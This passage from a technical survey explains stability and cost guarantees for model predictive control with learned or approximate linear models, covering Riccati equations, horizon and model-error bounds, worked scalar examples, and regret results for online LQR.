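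The linear model dx/dt = Ax + Bu may come from a least-squares fit or from linearising a neural ODE at the target. With a neural ODE, the model error w(x, u) = f(x, u) − Ax − Bu is the network's own error plus the nonlinear terms that linearising drops. If these two parts have proportional bounds with constants c₁ and c₂, then w has a proportional bound with a constant of at most c₁ + c₂.

### Two Riccati equations

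Let the cost be ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt, where the matrix Q weights deviations from the target and R weights control effort. Suppose that the lowest cost from x over an infinite horizon is xᵀPx for some symmetric matrix P. By Bellman's principle, this remaining cost falls along the optimal trajectory exactly as fast as the controller incurs cost, and no other input does better. So for every x,

min over u of [xᵀQx + uᵀRu + 2xᵀP(Ax + Bu)] = 0.

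Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −R⁻¹BᵀPx. With this input the bracket becomes a quadratic form in x that must vanish for every x, which leaves the algebraic Riccati equation

AᵀP + PA − PHP + Q = 0, with H = BR⁻¹Bᵀ.

Veldman and Zuazua assume that the model is controllable, meaning that some input can take it from any state to any other, and observable through the cost, meaning that no unforced motion away from the target is free. The equation then has exactly one positive definite solution, P∞. The model under the optimal feedback follows dx/dt = A∞x with A∞ = A − HP∞, and satisfies

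|x(t)| ≤ M∞ e^(−μ∞t) |x(0)|.

The rate μ∞ is the best that the analysis can promise, and everything else reduces it.

MPC plans over a finite horizon, where the lowest cost also depends on the time s left in the plan. It has the form xᵀP(s)x, and the same reasoning gives the differential Riccati equation

dP/ds = AᵀP + PA − PHP + Q, with P(0) = F,

where xᵀFx is the terminal cost and F = 0 if there is none. The planned input is u = −R⁻¹BᵀP(s)x, so the feedback weakens as the plan runs out. The algebraic equation describes the resting point of the differential one, and P(s) approaches P∞ as s grows.

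In the running example all four matrices equal 1, and the algebraic equation is 2P − P² + 1 = 0. Its positive solution is the familiar gain P∞ = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414, with μ∞ = 1.414 and M∞ = 1. Without a terminal cost, the differential equation has the solution

P(s) = tanh(√2 s) / (√2 − tanh(√2 s)).

If the controller replans almost continuously, s stays close to T, so the feedback is u = −P(T)x and the state decays at rate P(T) − 1.

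| Horizon T | P(T) | Gap to P∞ | 16.49 e^(−2.83T) | Decay rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.756 | 1.658 | 4.008 | −0.24 (diverges) |
| 1 | 1.689 | 0.725 | 0.974 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.358 | 0.0565 | 0.0576 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 2.411 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 1.41 |

The fourth column is the bound that Veldman and Zuazua prove for the third. In general it reads

‖P(s) − P∞‖ ≤ K₀ e^(−2μ∞s).

The exponent contains 2μ∞ because P measures a squared quantity. If D(s) = P∞ − P(s), subtracting the two Riccati equations gives

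dD/ds = A∞ᵀD + DA∞ + DHD.

The last term, which is quadratic in D, slows the convergence at first, when D is large. Once D is small, this term has little effect. A∞ then acts on D from both sides, and each side contributes a factor e^(−μ∞s). To account for the quadratic term, Veldman and Zuazua write D(s) = e^(A∞ᵀs) S(s) e^(A∞s) and show that S(s) grows to a finite limit. In the example, S rises from 2.41 to 16.49, which explains the constant in the table. If F = P∞, then D = 0 from the start and K₀ = 0.

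### The price of a short horizon

Suppose for now that the model is exact. During each control interval, the time left in the plan falls from T to T − τ, and then a new plan starts. The controller therefore only uses P(s) with s ≥ T − τ, so its feedback differs from the ideal feedback by at most a multiple of K₀e^(−2μ∞(T−τ)). This is why the stability condition involves T − τ rather than T alone.

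In the example with T = 1, almost continuous replanning stabilises the plant. If the controller instead carries out each plan to its end, so that τ = 1 as well, the deviation grows by 23 per cent per plan, although the model is perfect and the horizon is the same. The last part of each plan applies too little control, and the controller no longer replans before reaching it.

To turn the gap in feedback into a decay rate, write the state equation as the ideal loop plus a remainder:

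dx/dt = A∞x + H(P∞ − P)x.

The variation-of-constants formula expresses the solution of any equation dx/dt = A∞x + g(t) as

x(t) = e^(A∞t) x(0) + ∫₀ᵗ e^(A∞(t−s)) g(s) ds.

Each contribution g(s) thus decays at the ideal rate from the moment it enters. Taking norms, with K₁ = M∞‖H‖K₀, gives

|x(t)| ≤ M∞e^(−μ∞t)|x(0)| + K₁e^(−2μ∞(T−τ)) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−μ∞(t−s)) |x(s)| ds.

Now multiply by e^(μ∞t) and let z(t) = e^(μ∞t)|x(t)|. The inequality becomes a constant plus a multiple of the integral of z, and Gronwall's inequality limits the growth of z. Translated back to x, the result is

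|x(t)| ≤ M∞ e^(−μt) |x(0)|, with μ = μ∞ − K₁e^(−2μ∞(T−τ)).

The overshoot constant M∞ multiplies the bound only once, however many control intervals have passed. Applying the decay bound to each interval separately would add a factor of M∞ at every measurement, and for small τ these factors would outweigh the decay.

With K₁ = 16.49, the proof guarantees a positive decay rate in the example only when T − τ > 0.868. The exact threshold for continuous replanning is T = 0.623, where P(T) = 1, so the proof requires a horizon about 40 per cent longer than necessary. The estimate is much closer for longer horizons. At T = 2 and τ = 0.1, it guarantees a rate of 1.34, and the true rate is 1.35.

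Earlier continuous-time estimates, as Veldman and Zuazua describe them, typically guarantee a fraction of optimal performance equal to 1 minus a term proportional to 1/(τ(T − τ)). That guarantee becomes useless as τ approaches zero, as if measuring more often harmed the controller. The Riccati estimate improves as τ shrinks, because more of each plan is left unused. It also allows a cost that ignores some state variables, such as speeds, provided the model stays observable. The earlier estimates, however, also cover nonlinear models.

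Veldman and Zuazua also prove discrete-time counterparts, but only for an exact model. These theorems assume that the norm of the one-step closed-loop matrix is below 1. A stable system can violate this assumption in Euclidean distance, so one may first have to change the distance measure, as with the contracting systems in the previous section.

### Adding model error to the proof

With an inexact model, the plant moves away from the prediction between measurements. Let x̂ be the predicted state, restarted from x at each measurement, and let e = x̂ − x. The controller bases its input on the prediction, so u = −R⁻¹BᵀP(x + e), and the plant follows

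dx/dt = A∞x + H(P∞ − P)x − HPe + w(x, u).

The terms w and −HPe are new compared with the exact case. The term w is the model error acting directly on the plant, and −HPe arises because the controller reacts to a slightly outdated state. The proof below is slightly simplified. It first bounds e in terms of x within one control interval, then bounds x over all time.

Within an interval, plant and prediction receive the same input, so their difference obeys de/dt = Ae − w(x, u) and starts at zero. Assume the proportional bound |w(x, u)| ≤ c(|x| + |u|), and let k be the largest feedback gain ‖R⁻¹BᵀP(s)‖ in use. Then |u| ≤ k(|x| + |e|), and the model error is at most c(1 + k)|x| + ck|e|. Gronwall's inequality gives

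|e(t)| ≤ c(1 + k) e^((‖A‖+ck)τ) × ∫ |x| ds,

where the integral starts at the last measurement. The exponential contains only τ because each measurement resets e to zero. Li and Matzakos (2026), in *Long-Time Trajectory Approximation via SA-NODEs*, use the same device for predictions by neural ODEs, where resetting to the measured state confines the Gronwall factor to one time window.

The rest of the proof repeats the argument for the exact model with the extra terms included. The direct effect of w adds a multiple of c|x|. The effect of e adds a multiple of the integral of |x| since the last measurement. When the proof integrates that quantity over all time, each moment counts only until the end of its own control interval, which lasts at most τ. This produces the factor τ in the final term. A second use of Gronwall's inequality, now from time zero to t, gives |x(t)| ≤ M∞e^(−μt)|x(0)| with

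μ = μ∞ − K₁e^(−2μ∞(T−τ)) − K₂c − Kc(c + 1)τe^(K(c+1)τ).

Veldman and Zuazua write L for c. The constants K₁, K₂ and K depend on the model and the cost, but not on T, τ or c. If the largest gain k is known, then K₂ = M∞(1 + k).

The first deduction comes from the finite horizon, and a longer horizon or a suitable terminal cost can make it as small as desired. The term K₂c comes from the model error itself. No choice of T or τ reduces it, so stability requires K₂c < μ∞ however fast the computer is. The last term comes from relying on an imperfect prediction between measurements. It disappears as τ tends to zero, and also if the model is exact, because the prediction then stays correct.

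A controller with a fixed horizon should therefore replan as often as computation allows, since reducing τ shrinks both the first and last deductions. Veldman and Zuazua suggest adapting the interval during operation, measuring more often while outside disturbances are large.

The stability proof compares the model error only with its value at the target, which is zero, so it needs only a bound proportional to the distance from the target. Veldman and Zuazua state their theorem for the Lipschitz constant of w, which is a stronger condition. The proportional bound also covers errors such as 0.1x sin(1/x), which satisfies it with c = 0.1 but oscillates too fast near the target to have a Lipschitz constant.

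### How much error the example tolerates

Give the running example the terminal cost P∞, so that K₁ = 0 and the gain is always 2.414. Since M∞ = 1, K₂ = 3.414. Working out the last term explicitly gives

μ = 1.414 − 3.414c − 8.24c(1 + c)τe^(2.41(1+c)τ).

As τ → 0, the guaranteed rate is positive for c < 0.414, the same threshold that the Lyapunov function x² gave in the previous section. No proof based on the proportional bound alone can raise this threshold. The plant dx/dt = (1 + c)x + (1 − c)u has a model error of exactly c(x − u), and under u = −2.414x it follows dx/dt = (−1.414 + 3.414c)x, so its state stops converging at c = 0.414.

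This plant combines the two worst errors, a stronger instability and a weaker input than the model assumes. If only the coefficient of x is wrong, the loop tolerates an error of up to 1.414, more than three times as much. If only the input is weaker, the loop tolerates a loss of up to 58.6 per cent, just short of the 60 per cent in the earlier example of weak cooling. An error in the favourable direction, such as a plant less unstable than the model, speeds up convergence. A single number c cannot distinguish these cases, so the proof must assume the worst one.

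The control interval matters more when the model is wrong. The table gives decay rates for three plants, all controlled with the model dx/dt = x + u and the terminal cost P∞. The two plants that differ from the model both satisfy the proportional bound with c = 0.3.

| Control interval τ | Plant x + u | Plant x + 0.7u | Plant 1.3x + 0.7u | Guaranteed for c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.41 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
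| 0.05 | 1.41 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.30 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.35 | diverges | none |

The interval τ makes no difference when the model is exact. The plant 1.3x + 0.7u remains stable up to about τ = 0.43, but the guarantee ends at τ = 0.09. So the estimate is tight for the model error but loose for the delay, in this example by a factor of almost five. The looseness matters less with a better model. For c = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the formula guarantees a decay rate of 0.95, and the plant 1.1x + 0.9u achieves 1.03.

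The general constants can be much worse, because Veldman and Zuazua estimate the largest gain with K₀ + ‖P∞‖. Without a terminal cost, this estimate raises K₂ in the example from 3.41 to 19.9 and lowers the tolerated error from 0.414 to 0.071, even for an infinitely long horizon. This loss is avoidable because P(s) increases towards P∞ when it starts from zero, and the gain never exceeds 2.414. For a particular machine, it is better to compute the largest gain from the Riccati equation than to rely on the published expression.

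### Nonlinear plants and outside disturbances

For most nonlinear plants, the proportional constant c is small only near the target, so the theorem applies only there. If the plant is twice continuously differentiable and A and B are its exact derivatives at the target, c can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a small enough neighbourhood of the target. A linear model fitted to data rarely matches these derivatives exactly, and the mismatch sets a lower limit on c.

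For the plant dx/dt = x + u + 0.5x², the omitted term 0.5x² is at most 0.5r|x| when |x| ≤ r, so c = 0.5r, and the condition c < 0.414 gives r < 0.83. Every start within that distance converges under continuous replanning. The actual region of convergence is larger, because the loop follows dx/dt = −1.414x + 0.5x², which converges from every starting point below 2.83. Above 2.83, the omitted term exceeds the linear decay term, so the guarantee cannot extend further. If M∞ were larger than 1, the guaranteed starting region would have to be smaller than |x| < 0.83, so that temporary overshoot did not carry the state out of the neighbourhood where the bound on w holds.

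The theorem also allows an outside disturbance d(t), which adds to the bound on |x(t)| a term of the form

(constant/μ) × (largest |d| so far).

The loop is therefore input-to-state stable whenever μ > 0. The same argument covers a model that is wrong at the target if its constant error there is counted as part of d, so that only the remaining error needs a proportional bound. The bound on the leftover deviation has μ in its denominator, so it grows as the other errors reduce the decay rate. For example, a constant push of 0.05 left a deviation of 0.035 in the previous section, but it leaves 0.13 if the plant is 1.3x + 0.7u.

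### The trajectory that MPC approaches

As T − τ grows and τ shrinks, Veldman and Zuazua's convergence theorem gives the limit of the trajectory on the real plant:

dz/dt = f(z, −R⁻¹BᵀP∞z) + d(t).

This is the plant under the feedback that would be optimal if the model were exact. The proof requires K₂c < μ∞. It now also requires the full Lipschitz condition, because it compares the model error at two states, one on each trajectory.

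As the horizon grows, the controller's feedback for the plant x + 0.7u approaches u = −2.41x, whereas the optimal feedback for that plant is u = −3.17x. Outside disturbances cause a similar gap, because the best response to a disturbance depends on its future values, and the controller has no information about those.

### What the simulations test

Veldman and Zuazua simulate a chain of 11 unit masses joined by springs of stiffness 100. The only input is a force on the first mass. The cost penalises positions and effort but not speeds, and there is no terminal cost. The initial positions range from −0.5 to 0.5 along the chain. With an exact model and τ = 0.5, the computed control approaches the infinite-horizon optimum as T − τ increases. Reducing τ with T − τ fixed makes no visible difference, which agrees with the theory for an exact model.

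They then introduce two kinds of error. In the first, the model omits a constant unit force on the last mass. In the second, the system matrix is perturbed so that every mass receives an extra acceleration of 0.3 times its speed, as if friction had the wrong sign. In both cases, a smaller τ brings the control closer to the limit predicted by the convergence theorem, provided T − τ is large enough.

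The second test is well outside the theorem's conditions. The chain has a decay rate of only μ∞ ≈ 0.015, because a force at one end has little influence on the fastest vibrations. The error has c = 0.3, and K₂ is never less than 1, so K₂c is at least twenty times μ∞. A first-order eigenvalue calculation indicates that the loop is unstable, because negative friction of 0.3 shifts the decay rate of each lightly damped vibration by about −0.15, ten times the decay rate of the slowest-decaying vibration. The simulated control can still track its predicted limit over a finite time, but that limit is a slowly growing trajectory. The simulation therefore supports the claim about convergence to the limit but is not evidence of stability.

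The small μ∞ also makes the chain a poor test of convergence rates. To reduce e^(−2μ∞(T−τ)) to 0.1, the plan would have to extend about 77 time units beyond the control interval. The second example avoids the problem by using the same chain matrix for heat conduction between 11 cells, with a heater at one end. Here μ∞ ≈ 0.30, and the simulations show two trends:

- With an exact model, the distance between the MPC control and the optimal control falls exponentially in T − τ. The text accompanying the plot gives the rate as e^(−μ∞(T−τ)), while the theorem has 2μ∞ in the exponent. The text has probably lost a factor of 2, since a slower rate would contradict the proven bound.
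- With a constant disturbance or a perturbed system matrix, and with T − τ = 4 throughout, the distance to the predicted limit is a straight-line function of τ. The line need not pass through zero, because e^(−2μ∞ × 4) is still about 0.09 and the finite horizon leaves a remainder.

The matrix error c is again 0.3, this time added to the growth rate of every cell's temperature. For this system K₂ is at least 2, so K₂c is at least 0.6 and the stability condition also fails. The loop is still stable in the limit, but the error shifts every closed-loop eigenvalue by exactly 0.3, which leaves a decay rate below 0.01. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in this example the loop is stable for a c at least twice as large as the condition allows.

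In both examples, Veldman and Zuazua choose the model errors by hand instead of learning a model from data. The simulations therefore test how the control depends on T and τ, but not whether a fitted model would meet the condition on c.

### Noise and nonlinear models

*Mean-Square Stability of Continuous-Time Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (Lü, Ma and Zuazua, 2025) extends the argument to plants with random noise that grows with the state and the input and vanishes at the target. It bounds the expected value of |x(t)|². The bound's decay rate is an ideal value, 2λ∞, reduced as before by the short horizon, through a term in e^(−2λ∞(T−τ)), and by the model error, through terms proportional to it, some of which grow with τ. The constant for the short horizon can be computed in advance by integrating the Riccati equation until its solution is close enough to P∞.

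For nonlinear plants, the result is local and allows the nonlinear terms to grow polynomially, but not exponentially, far from the target. The controller computes its input from a linear equation with noise, whose solution occasionally takes very large values, so the expected value of an exponential of that input may be infinite. Without noise, the input stays bounded on each interval and the restriction is unnecessary.

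Lü and colleagues assume that the same random path drives the plant and the controller's internal model, which limits the practical use of this version. A controller that measures the state only every τ time units would not ordinarily have access to the noise that has acted since the last measurement, and an independently simulated path would add its own error.

Extending the argument to nonlinear models is harder because the optimal input then depends on the gradient of the value function, and the proof would need an explicit rate at which the gradient for horizon T approaches the infinite-horizon gradient. Veldman and Zuazua outline this approach but point out that, with nonlinear dynamics or constraints, value functions generally have kinks where no gradient exists. In *Neural Predictive Control to Coordinate Discrete- and Continuous-Time Models for Time-Series Analysis*, Li, Guo and colleagues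 (2025) apply the Riccati argument to neural ODEs by treating the network as a linear system plus a small error. They classify and forecast time series, using a recurrent network to choose the inputs that steer the neural ODE's internal state. The original condition still applies, since a network with strong curvature has a large c.

The linear, unconstrained case also has limited practical use. If P∞ is easy to compute and the state can be measured continuously, an engineer can apply u = −R⁻¹BᵀP∞x directly instead of optimising online. As Veldman and Zuazua acknowledge, MPC saves computation only when the state has very many dimensions or the problem includes constraints or nonlinear dynamics. The theorem is most useful for explaining how the error terms combine, in a setting simple enough to calculate them.

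### Learning the Riccati solution itself

So far the model has been approximate and the Riccati solution exact. In *Learning the Riccati Solution Operator for Time-Varying LQR via Deep Operator Networks*, Chen, Biccari and Wang (2026) instead take the matrices A, B, Q and R as known and train a network to approximate the solution P. The network is a neural operator, so its input can be a whole function of time, such as a matrix A(t) that changes as a machine warms up. One part converts the system's matrices into coefficients, another converts time into a set of basis functions, and the sum of their products approximates P(t). The aim is to save time, because a standard solver has to start again whenever the matrices change, as they would if a controller kept updating its model from new data.

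The stability proof has the same structure as the one for a short horizon. If the network's output P̂ differs from the true solution by at most ε at all times, the closed-loop matrix changes by at most C₀ε. Let μ₀ be the decay rate under the exact solution and M the overshoot constant. Variation of constants and Gronwall's inequality then give a decay rate of at least

μ₀ − MC₀ε.

The approximation error takes the place of K₀e^(−2μ∞(T−τ)). In the running example C₀ = M = 1, and P̂ can be up to 1.414 too small before the state stops converging. An overestimate wastes effort but does not endanger stability here. Near the optimum the extra cost is of order ε², so a small error in P̂ raises the cost only slightly.

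Chen and colleagues state this theorem for a finite interval [0, T], with constants that may depend on T. On a finite interval, even a growing solution satisfies a bound of the form Me^(−μt) if M is large enough. The theorem therefore implies lasting stability only when the constants do not depend on T, as when the matrices are constant.

For constant matrices, the networks were trained and tested on randomly generated systems, including some that are unstable without control. The table shows how often the learned feedback stabilised a test system.

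| State dimensions | Test systems | Stabilised | Speed-up over standard solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30,000 in ten trials | 29,997 | 377 times |
| 4, trained from scratch | 1,000 | 97.8% | 288 times |
| 4, reusing the 3-dimensional network | 1,000 | 97.5% | 361 times |
| 10 | 200 | 197 | 582 times |

The 10-dimensional systems all had the same structure, out of 42 possible. Reusing the smaller network cut trainable parameters by 95 per cent and training time by 77 per cent. For time-varying matrices, the learned operator was 1,723 times as fast as numerical integration in 3 dimensions and 210 times as fast in 10. Training for the 10-dimensional case took about 8.3 hours.

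Chen and colleagues examined one of the three failures in 3 dimensions and found that the error exceeded the theorem's threshold. They take this as evidence that the threshold is sharp. But if the theorem is correct, the error must exceed the threshold in every failure that meets its assumptions. To show sharpness, they would have to show that systems with errors just above the threshold usually fail. They attribute the three failures in 10 dimensions to systems outside the theorem's assumptions.

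The theorem requires a bound on the largest error, which, as with learned dynamics, a low average error does not provide. In 3 dimensions the mean squared error was 0.0055, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.07 in P, but a few systems still had errors large enough to destabilise them. Approximation theory guarantees that a sufficiently accurate network exists for a bounded family of systems, but not that training will find it. The network also does not force P̂ to be symmetric and positive definite, which would help to ensure stability. For constant matrices, computing the eigenvalues of A − HP̂ before using the feedback detects every case that is unstable on the model, but loses some of the speed gained.

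If A and B also come from data, passing that check does not determine how the plant behaves, because the model error adds to the error in P̂. With continuous replanning, the guaranteed decay rate is about μ∞ − M∞‖H‖ε − K₂c when ε is small. In the running example, if P̂ is 0.2 too small and the model has c = 0.3, the decay rate would be at least 0.25, compared with the original 1.414.

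## What model error costs and how far ahead to plan

A stable loop can still have a high cost. In the running example, the feedback u = −1.1x stabilises the reactor, but the deviation decays at a rate of only 0.1. From x = 1, the total cost is 11.05, about 4.6 times the optimum of 2.41.

For any stabilising feedback u = −kx, the total cost from x = 1 is (1 + k²)/(2(k − 1)). With k* = 2.414, it exceeds the optimum by exactly

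(k − k*)² / (2(k − 1)).

The numerator is a square because the cost curve is flat at its minimum. The denominator is twice the decay rate, so a small error in the feedback adds little to the cost unless the loop is close to instability.

Model error has the same effect. Suppose the controller plans far ahead with the model dx/dt = x + u and therefore applies u = −2.414x, but the input affects the real system less than it affects the model.

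| Real strength of the input | Best gain for the plant | Extra cost of using 2.414 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.50 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 2.61 | 0.5% |
| 80% | 2.85 | 2.9% |
| 70% | 3.17 | 9.2% |
| 50% | 4.24 | 95% |
| 41% | 5.08 | unbounded (diverges) |

Doubling the error from 5 to 10 per cent multiplies the extra cost by about four and a half, close to the factor of four that a quadratic law gives. Above 10 per cent, the cost rises faster because the loop is approaching instability.

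### The quadratic law

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove the general result for plants of the form x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, where w is random noise. The noise keeps the state from settling, so they measure the average cost per step, J. The controller applies the feedback that would be optimal over an infinite horizon if its estimates Â and B̂ were exact. Each estimate differs from the true matrix by at most c in norm, which gives a proportional error bound with constant c.

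The proof has three steps. First, a small model error changes the solution P of the Riccati equation by at most a multiple of c. Second, the optimal input minimises a quadratic function built from P, Â and B̂. This function curves upwards at a guaranteed minimum rate, so a small change in it moves the minimum only slightly, and the gain K also changes by at most a multiple of c. Third, every stabilising gain K satisfies

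J(K) − J* = tr[Σ (K − K*)ᵀ(R + BᵀP*B)(K − K*)],

where the asterisk marks the optimum for the real plant and Σ is the covariance of the state under K. This is the matrix version of the reactor formula, and Σ is large when the loop is slow to remove disturbances. Together the steps give J − J* ≤ Cc², provided c is small enough.

This controller's guarantee holds only when the model error c is small enough. Mania and colleagues compare the controller with an earlier robust design by Dean and colleagues, which explicitly allows for model error. The robust design guarantees that the extra cost is at most proportional to c. That bound is worse for small errors, but it also holds for larger ones. For the first controller's guarantee, no single C or limit on c works for all plants. For example, if an unstable or marginal plant has an input of strength c and the model sets that strength to zero,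 the input cannot stabilise the modelled plant, so the model's Riccati equation has no stabilising solution.

*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) shows that, with suitably scaled costs and noise, the extra cost is at most 142‖P*‖⁸ times the sum of the squared errors in the two matrices. For the scalar plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with cost x² + u² and unit noise, P* = 1.95 and the constant 142‖P*‖⁸ is about 30,000, while a direct calculation for small errors gives 3.8.

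*A Frequency Domain Approach to Bounding Riccati Equation Perturbations* (Newton, Balzano and Seiler, 2026) bounds the change in P itself. The result also covers costs that ignore some state variables, as long as those variables decay on their own when they have no effect on the cost. For the scalar plant, the formula limits the increase in P to about 73 times a small error in the plant and cost data, while the true increase is at most 5.8 times that error.

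The error of a fitted linear model typically shrinks as 1/√n with n samples, so by the quadratic law the extra cost shrinks as 1/n. According to *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025), this rate matches the lower limit for learning from such data up to a constant factor.

### A short plan with a wrong model

These results assume an infinite horizon. *Suboptimality Analysis of Receding-Horizon Quadratic Control With Unknown Linear Systems* (Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter, 2026) extends them to MPC with a horizon of N steps and a terminal cost xᵀFx. The extra cost then depends on the model error c, N and the terminal-cost error p = ‖F − P*‖.

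The controller computes its feedback backwards from the end of the plan. It starts with P₀ = F and repeats

P_(i+1) = Q + ÂᵀP_iÂ − ÂᵀP_iB̂(R + B̂ᵀP_iB̂)⁻¹B̂ᵀP_iÂ.

After N − 1 repetitions, the matrix P_(N−1) gives the cost that the controller assigns to the state following its first input, and it determines the feedback. With N = 1, the controller uses F directly.

If the model is exact, subtracting P* from both sides gives

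P_(i+1) − P* = L_iᵀ(P_i − P*)L*,

where L_i is the closed-loop matrix under the feedback computed from P_i, and L* is the optimal one. As in continuous time, the terminal-cost error therefore shrinks geometrically. A wrong model adds a new error in every iteration, and the later iterations shrink that error too. With a single contraction factor q < 1, the bound that Shi and colleagues derive has the form

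‖P_i − P*‖ ≤ ζ[qⁱp + m(1 + q + … + q^(i−1))],

where ζ is a constant and m, the error added per iteration, is proportional to c when c is small. Summing the series gives

‖P_i − P*‖ ≤ ζ[(p − m/(1 − q))qⁱ + m/(1 − q)].

The horizon N appears in the bound only through qⁱ, with i = N − 1. If p is larger than m/(1 − q), each additional step lowers the bound, so an infinite horizon is best. If p is smaller, each step raises it, and the best choice is N = 1. The extra running cost is at most a multiple of (c + ‖P_(N−1) − P*‖)², so the same horizon minimizes its bound.

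With a long horizon, F has little effect, and the feedback is close to the one given by the model's Riccati solution. Lengthening the horizon therefore helps if F is worse than this solution and hurts if F is better. F can be better only if it contains information that the model lacks, for instance from a value function learned through experience with the plant. If the designer computes F from the model's Riccati equation, every horizon gives the same feedback in this unconstrained setting.

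### A worked case

The plant is again x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, but the model has 1.0 in place of 1.2. The Riccati solution is 1.95 for the plant and 1.62 for the model. Near 1.62, each step of the model's Riccati iteration removes about 85 per cent of the remaining distance. The table gives the extra running cost on the plant for three terminal costs.

| Horizon N | F = 0 | F = 1.95 (exact) | F = 100 |
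|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | diverges | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 25.5% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 7.3% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| very long | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

Planning further ahead is better without a terminal cost. Shi and colleagues prove that this always holds for their bound when F = 0, because a one-step plan then applies no input. With the exact terminal cost, the shortest plan is best, and planning further ahead nearly doubles the extra cost.

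The last column is an exception to the rule, because its best horizon is N = 2. The plant's optimal gain is 0.79. The one-step gain is too strong, at 0.99, because the terminal cost is huge. The long-horizon gain is too weak, at 0.62, because the plant is harder to control than the model predicts. With N = 2 the two errors partly cancel and the gain is 0.67. The bound adds the absolute values of the errors, so it cannot account for this cancellation.

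Simulations by Shi and colleagues show the same mixture. They drew five random plants with 10 states and 2 inputs, and perturbed each plant's matrices and Riccati solution five times, which gave 25 controllers. Most did best either at N = 1 or at the longest horizon before the cost levelled off. A few did best in between, but the two examples shown, at N = 2 and N = 3, were only slightly better than a long horizon. All the perturbations came from the same narrow range, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often intermediate horizons are best when models are poor.

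Shi and colleagues state that their bound covers the worst model within the allowed error and is better suited to qualitative insight than to use as a practical error bound. For the scalar plant, the theorem is much stricter than stability requires. One of its conditions is that c plus the bound on ‖P_(N−1) − P*‖ be at most 0.00045. In the table c is 0.2, and with a long horizon the loop would remain stable until the model's coefficient fell below about 0.39, an error of 0.81. The errors in the 25 simulations also exceeded the theorem's limit, so the pattern it describes seems to extend well beyond the region where the proof applies.

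### The controllability index

Even where the bound favours an infinite horizon, a finite N is enough in practice. Shi and colleagues relate the required length to the controllability index, the smallest number i for which the matrix

[B, AB, …, A^(i−1)B]

has full rank. This is the number of steps in which suitable inputs can bring the plant from any state to any other. A plant with as many independent inputs as states has index 1. The chain of 11 masses in the previous section has 22 positions and speeds but only one input, so its sampled version has index 22.

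The guaranteed rate of convergence increases once the number of Riccati iterations reaches the index. Before then, the inputs cannot yet reach some directions of the state, and the terminal cost still influences the result. Shi and colleagues therefore suggest starting with N equal to the index or one more, and tuning from there. If the index is unknown, the number of states can replace it. Their 25 random controllers had index 5, and in every case the cost levelled off once N exceeded 5.

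This advice needs care when sampling is fast, because the index is measured in steps, not time. Sampled every 0.1 time units, the reactor still has index 1, so the rule suggests N = 1 or 2, which covers at most 0.2 time units. Without a terminal cost, the reactor needs a plan longer than 0.62 time units, so it would diverge. The faster rate guarantees a reduction of only about 5 per cent per iteration, so it does not help much here.

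### Learning during operation

A controller that keeps updating its model must also sometimes disturb the plant to learn about it, which adds to the control cost. Regret measures the total cost added by learning, as the sum over T steps of operation of the cost incurred minus the optimal average cost J*. (In this subsection, T is not the length of a plan.) If regret grows more slowly than T, the average cost approaches the optimum.

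Mania and colleagues add random exploration noise of variance σ² to the input. After T steps, the model error is about 1/(σ√T). By the quadratic law, the extra cost from model error is then about 1/(σ²T) per step, or 1/σ² in total, while the noise itself adds about Tσ². Choosing σ² = 1/√T balances the two and gives regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If the extra cost were proportional to the model error instead of its square, regret would be of order T^(2/3). Over a million steps, regret would be about 1,000 in the quadratic case and 10,000 in the proportional case, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

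Shi and colleagues replace the infinite horizon in such an algorithm with N steps and no terminal cost. At time t the extra cost per step is at most a multiple of

(μ^(N−1) + t^(−1/4))², with μ < 1,

where the first term comes from the short horizon and the second from the model error. For a fixed N, they obtain regret of order Tμ^N + √T, again up to logarithmic factors. The first term grows in proportion to T, because a short plan remains suboptimal even after the controller has learned the plant perfectly. If N grows as the logarithm of time, the horizon error shrinks along with the model error and the regret falls to order √T.

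For the scalar plant, this remedy takes only three more steps of horizon. With an exact model and F = 0, a horizon of 3 wastes 0.0044 per step, or 4,400 over a million steps. A horizon of 6 wastes less than 0.1 over the same period.

Shi and colleagues ran each controller 100 times on a plant with three states and two inputs. Regret grew linearly with time when N = 3 and with the square root of time when N increased logarithmically. To make the algorithm work, they had to replace the theoretical error bound with tuning parameters, because the bound was so conservative that the algorithm would hardly ever have accepted its own model. The modified version has no proven regret guarantee. It also started from the optimal gain for the true plant, which would be unknown in practice, although they say this choice does not affect the growth rates.

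Simchowitz and Foster prove that no algorithm can achieve regret that grows more slowly than √T for every unknown linear plant. If the controller always applies u = −0.79x to the scalar plant, the data determine only the closed-loop coefficient, 1.2 − 0.79 = 0.41. A plant with coefficients 1.28 and 1.1 instead of 1.2 and 1 would produce the same data, but its best gain is 0.82. To tell the two plants apart, the controller has to depart from the input it estimates to be best, which worsens performance each time.

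*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) identifies when the ambiguity is harmless. If the objective does not penalize control effort, the best gain for a scalar plant is the ratio of its two coefficients, and all plants that fit the data under that gain share the same ratio. After a short exploratory phase, the controller can then follow its current model, and expected regret grows only as the square of log T. The same holds whenever all the plants that the data cannot distinguish have the same optimal feedback. The scalar plant fails this condition when effort is penalized and both coefficients are unknown.

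### Limits on the input

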